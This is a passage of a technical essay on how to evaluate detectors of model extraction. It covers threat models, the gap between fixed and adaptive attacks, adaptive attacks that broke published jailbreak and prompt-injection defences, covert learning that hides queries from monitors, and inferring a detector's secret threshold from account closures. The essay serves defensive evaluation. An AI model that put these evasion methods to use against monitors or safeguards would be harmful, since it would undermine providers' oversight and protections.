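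Khilar's campaign of mathematics questions comes closest to supporting a claim of protection against known tools. The detector raised an alarm in the first week, the surrogate's gain was measured, and false alarms occurred in just under 2% of weeks. The test would still need answers from a live victim model and a population in which colluders are rare.

The cost and protection claims also need a description of the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers who test defences against adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier) to state a *threat model*, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a defence is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For an extraction detector, a usable protection claim might concern an attacker who knows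 the detection method but not this week's threshold, and who has 1,000 accounts, a million queries and a good public starting model. The provider would claim that this attacker can't train a surrogate with more than 70% agreement, and that the detector flags at most 0.1% of honest accounts a month.

A threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. If a provider claims only to catch attacks that use synthetic images, a successful attack with natural photographs shows that the claim is narrow but doesn't refute it.

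### The argument against relying on fixed attacks

Attackers respond to defences, but a test with fixed attacks covers only attacks designed without the detector in mind. The test's detection rate therefore puts no bound on how often the detector would catch attacks designed with it in mind.

The disclosed campaigns support the premise that attackers respond, but mostly by opening new accounts or switching to a different company's model. Public evidence of attackers rewriting their queries to satisfy a statistical test is much scarcer. Alibaba's pipeline, as Anthropic describes it, put the same fixed prompt into every request. An attacker has a reason to adapt only if it would lose more to the detector than by adapting. In Khilar's tests, the plain campaign gave the attacker a better surrogate than the stealthy one did, even though the monitor caught it. So some attackers won't respond, but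 if they ignore a detector because its alarm comes too late, their failure to adapt is hardly evidence of protection.

Most published tests use fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Juuti and colleagues, for example, designed their own attacks to copy models well rather than to avoid detection. One of these attacks, T-RND, still evaded PRADA at some thresholds, so an attack can evade a detector even if it wasn't designed to.

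Attackers look for the cases a detector misses, so a fixed set of attacks is also not a random sample of what they will do. If it were, 300 detections in 300 attacks would suggest that the detector would catch about 99% or more of future attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding such a failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

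The conclusion is too strong as it stands, because a fixed-attack test does bound something. Let $K_a$ be the capability at alarm for attack $a$, $S$ the set of attacks in the test, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. Then

$$\max_{a\in S} K_a \;\le\; \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} K_a$$

A protection claim needs an upper limit on the right-hand side, but the test gives only a lower one. A fixed attack that succeeds can therefore refute the claim, but one that fails can't establish it. In the October benchmark by Liu and colleagues, MMD flagged none of the 20 SeqKD batches. That result is enough to conclude, without an adaptive attacker, that MMD on batches of 50 doesn't protect a model against that attack. MMD's perfect score on QEDKS doesn't compensate, because an attacker can choose SeqKD.

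Tests of other defences show how much results can differ between fixed and adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences for language models. Some guard against jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to produce forbidden content, and others against prompt injections, in which text from a third party takes control of the model. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For one defence, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Four of the twelve were separate detectors, and adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

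Those percentages don't apply to model extraction. In the automated tests of detectors, the attacker received the detector's confidence score as feedback and needed only one successful prompt. Someone copying a model needs many answers, may lose an account with each failed attempt and has to keep the queries useful for training. Evasion could therefore be much harder. The study does show that a defence's performance against old attacks can be a nearly worthless predictor of its performance against new ones.

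A test with fixed attacks could support a claim of protection if a separate proof showed that every useful attack must have the property the detector measures. The test would then need to show that the detector measures that property correctly. Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor for decision trees seems to measure such a property. It trains its own tree on each user's queries and the model's answers, and it seems obvious that a user can't learn more from them than the monitor can.

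### Limits that apply to every detector

In cryptography, that assumption can fail. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies a learner whose queries and answers are all visible to an observer. It constructs algorithms that let the learner find a good model while the observer gains nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. The learner's advantage over the observer is that it knows the secret random choices it made before each query.

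Suppose a function takes four bits and returns 1 if the first and third differ, and 0 otherwise. For functions of this type, adding two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, also adds their answers. The learner already knows that the random inputs 0110 and 1101 both give 1, and wants the answer for 1000 without sending that input. It sends the sum of all three, 0011, which looks as random as the other two, and gets the answer 1. Subtracting the two known answers leaves 1, which is the answer for 1000.

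An observer could still discover which inputs went into the sum by solving linear equations. To prevent this, the learner also flips a few bits at random, which turns reconstructing the sum into *learning parity with noise*, a problem cryptographers believe is hard. The flipped bits also corrupt some answers. For decision trees, the learner can't decode individual answers correctly and has to extract the pattern from the whole set.

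The result for decision trees rests on several assumptions:

- Learning parity with noise is so hard that even algorithms with nearly exponential running time fail.
- The observer has only polynomial computing time and doesn't alter the answers.
- The learner can query any string of bits, and ordinary examples are uniformly random strings.
- The learner wants a model about as accurate as the best decision tree of polynomial size.

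Canetti and Karchmer conclude that covert learning can circumvent monitors that look for extraction in a user's queries, citing PRADA and Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor as examples. For a real service, the assumption about random examples matters most, because the proof makes the learner indistinguishable only from a user who sends random inputs. A provider whose customers send photographs of traffic signs and never noise could flag the learner immediately. Flagging it would be harder for PRADA with the customers in its own evaluation, since a third of the simulated clients for each model, apart from the driving clients, sent random noise.

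"Polynomial" also describes only how the number of queries grows with the size of the problem, so a particular attack could take a thousand queries or a trillion. The theorem shows that a monitor can't always learn as much from a stream of queries as the person who sent them, but it doesn't give an attacker a working method against a language model.

Khilar's limit on population monitors applies when some benign group behaves exactly like the campaign in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and it requires no assumption about computing power. If the monitor's false-positive rate is $\alpha$ per week, its detection rate can't exceed $\alpha/\pi$. For example, when $\pi$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is 1%, the detection rate is at most 10%.

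This formula holds only if the benign group's combined queries follow the same probability distribution as the colluders' queries and are independent of the rest of the week's traffic. Matching the colluders' queries only in topic doesn't meet this condition.

If the match is imperfect, the limit loosens. Let $\delta$ be the *total variation distance* between campaign and benign group, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. An alarm is such an event, so

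$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi} + \delta$$

With the same $\alpha$ and $\pi$, a distance of 5% raises the limit from 10% to 15%, and a distance of 90% removes it. Judging behavior over a longer period can also raise the limit. Many teams might test a model on mathematics questions for a week, but far fewer would keep up the same pattern for three months. If the provider judges twelve weeks together, $\pi$ becomes the probability that a benign group matches the campaign for all twelve. Once $\pi$ is no greater than $\alpha$, the formula allows a detection rate of 100%.

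A limit on all detectors shows that no detector can do better if an attacker behaves in a certain way. Whether a given attacker can behave that way depends on skill, data and supply. When Khilar had a language model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of real users, only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as user-like. A classifier correctly ranked a random rewrite against a random real message in 97 to 98% of comparisons. That implies a distance $\delta$ of at least about 75% for single messages, and the distance between whole campaigns can't be smaller. Selecting the most convincing rewrites produced a campaign that the monitors missed, but only by repeating a small number of questions.

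Even an attacker who relays real customers' requests may not reach the limit, because an account that mixes many people's conversations could look different from one person's account. Khilar did not test this. However, real monitors fall well short of the limit, so a much cruder imitation may be enough to evade them.

Theory can also limit the attacker. Suppose that the provider knows which accounts to watch and can recognise a query on the valuable topic in any wording. If ordinary users send a share $p$ of their queries on the topic, an attacker who sends $n$ queries can add only about

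$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

on-topic queries before the best test is likely to raise an alarm. In Khilar's data $p$ is 1.48%. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries, the attacker could send 291 on-topic queries at the ordinary rate and about 51 more. That makes 342 useful answers from 19,680 queries, or one in 58. Sending four times as many queries would only double the extra 51.

This would be a strong cost claim, because counting on-topic queries works no matter how the attacker writes the rest. The provider needs no list of attacks but must know both the topic and the accounts. In a further calculation, the provider knows only what type of user each account resembles. With 100,000 accounts, 0.25% of which belong to users who mainly ask about the topic, an attacker could add about 14 accounts of that type over twelve weeks before the best test would probably detect them.

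### Which claims the usual replies rescue

Most providers have no such proof, but there are reasonable arguments for their fixed-attack tests. One is that many attackers use standard tools. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, yet they still call detectors useful against unsophisticated and opportunistic attackers. This is a good defence of the known-tools claim, and for many providers that claim may be enough to justify a detector.

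The value of a claim of protection against known tools depends on how much of the extraction is done with those tools. Suppose that 90% of campaigns use known tools but collect only 20% of the answers attackers obtain. A detector that blocks 95% of these campaigns and 10% of the others stops 86.5% of all campaigns. If the blocked campaigns in each group are of average size for that group, the detector prevents only 27% of the extraction. The claim can also suddenly stop being true, because once one expert builds an evasion method into a public tool, everyone who uses the tool has it.

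Another reply is that the provider can keep the threshold secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a threat model if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A threshold is easy to replace, but an attacker can extract it by observing whether the provider closes an account. Each observation can at best halve the range of possible values, so ten could narrow the range to about a thousandth. Random traffic and delayed closures would slow this down. A new random threshold for each window is a better secret, but an attacker who stays below the lowest possible value doesn't need to know it.

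Nasr and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps a defence called MELON, which runs the language model a second time with a dummy request that the attacker isn't supposed to know and compares the model's actions in the two runs. An attack without explicit knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy helped, but the defence was still weak. For an extraction detector, secrecy can support a claim that attackers need more accounts, if the evaluator measures how many accounts an attacker loses while learning the threshold.

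Providers also point out, correctly, that detection is only one layer of defence. A cost or protection claim may hold for the whole system, but the evaluator then has to attack the whole system. The layers' miss rates can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. In the October benchmark, MMD missed 20 of 40 attack batches over the two query sets together, and SEAT missed 19. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 24% of the batches. They both missed 19 of the 40, or 48%, because the SeqKD queries defeat both detectors for the same reason. Payment records or limits on account creation would probably fail on different occasions from a query detector, so they make a better second layer than another query detector.

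One reply is that a provider only needs to deter copying by making it too expensive. This argument is harder to accept for adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence is no more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Model extraction is different because a surrogate has a market value. If a copy would save its owner $50,000, a defence that raises the cost of copying from $20,000 to $60,000 removes the financial motive.

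Some defences try to make extraction more expensive. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes one that requires the customer's computer to complete a calculation to get an answer. Such a defence doesn't have to identify attackers, but it still has to add a lot to their costs. If each answer required ten seconds of computing at five cents an hour, 100,000 answers would cost the attacker an extra $14. Even the 151 million exchanges of the Alibaba campaign would cost only about $21,000 more.

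Deterrence therefore supports a cost claim, but only with the right comparison. For a surrogate of quality $q$, the factor is

$$R(q) = \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest attack with the detector}}{\text{cost of the cheapest attack without it}}$$

The numerator, the price of the cheapest attack that evades the detector, is hard to measure. An evaluator who tries three evasions knows only the price of the cheapest of the three, and the true factor is lower if an attacker finds a cheaper one. Testing fixed attacks doesn't help much, because even if the detector stops one method, the price of the next-best one is still unknown. A higher price also doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to pay it. Tripling the price stops somebody who wants to save $50,000, but a company that would save $5 million can treat the difference as an ordinary expense.

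### When a failed attack counts as evidence

An adaptive test can also give false reassurance. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them against adaptive attackers. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the attack must be carefully tuned to each defence.

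An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is poor. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them. The detector's designers usually run the first test, so after spending months trying to make the detector work, they have to try equally hard to break it.

A little probability shows why the effort matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that an affordable evasion exists, and let $s$ be the probability that the testers would find it if it did. After they fail, the probability that it exists is

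$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With $p$ at 80%, which is only an illustration, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the testers would find an existing evasion | Probability that one exists after they fail |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 69% | 55% |
| 90% | 29% |

A quick, failed attempt to evade the detector hardly changes the initial estimate of whether an evasion exists. The 69% is the success rate of Nasr and colleagues' automated search on a selected set of cases. Human attackers in their competition, which had more than 500 participants, collectively succeeded in all of those cases. Even if a search as good as theirs failed, it would still be slightly more likely than not that an evasion exists. A second attempt helps most if it uses a different method, since two nearly identical attacks will probably miss the same weakness.

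A reader can estimate $s$ only from a description of the work. The description should say who attacked the detector, for how long, with how many queries and accounts, what they knew, which versions they tried and how they tuned each one. For example, Juuti and colleagues failed to make dummy images that fooled PRADA, but one of their searches had become too slow, and a faster one could succeed.

Some checks can expose a weak attack before anybody draws conclusions from it. Several items in Carlini and colleagues' checklist have natural equivalents for extraction:

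- The attack should succeed against a detector that the evaluator has deliberately weakened. If it fails there too, the attack is probably at fault.
- An attacker who knows the detector should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since the knowledge is optional.
- A larger budget should never lower the best surrogate the attacker can get.
- The evaluator should keep making the attack stronger or better hidden until it succeeds, so that the results show where the detector fails.

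The mixed-traffic test in the June study by Liu and colleagues does not reach that last point, because MMD still catches more than half of the windows with 5% attack queries, the lowest share tested. Testing windows with 2% and 1% attack queries would show how quickly detection falls to the false-positive rate. Carlini and colleagues also warn against treating their checklist as a certificate, because a useless defence can satisfy every item.

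Publishing failures also helps. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and released all of them, including the 74 that were wrong. No outside party recorded when he wrote them, but the list shows how often the designer of a monitor misjudged it. If a report lists only successful predictions, or only the final version of an attack, readers can't tell how many predictions failed or how many earlier versions there were.

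Further attempts take less work when testers have access to the detector. In an earlier review of defences against adversarial examples, the reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the full code and the trained model, preferably with a single command that runs everything. A company may not want to publish a detector it relies on, but it can give outside testers the code and the details in private. Nasr and colleagues recommend that human attackers in industry tests receive that kind of information.
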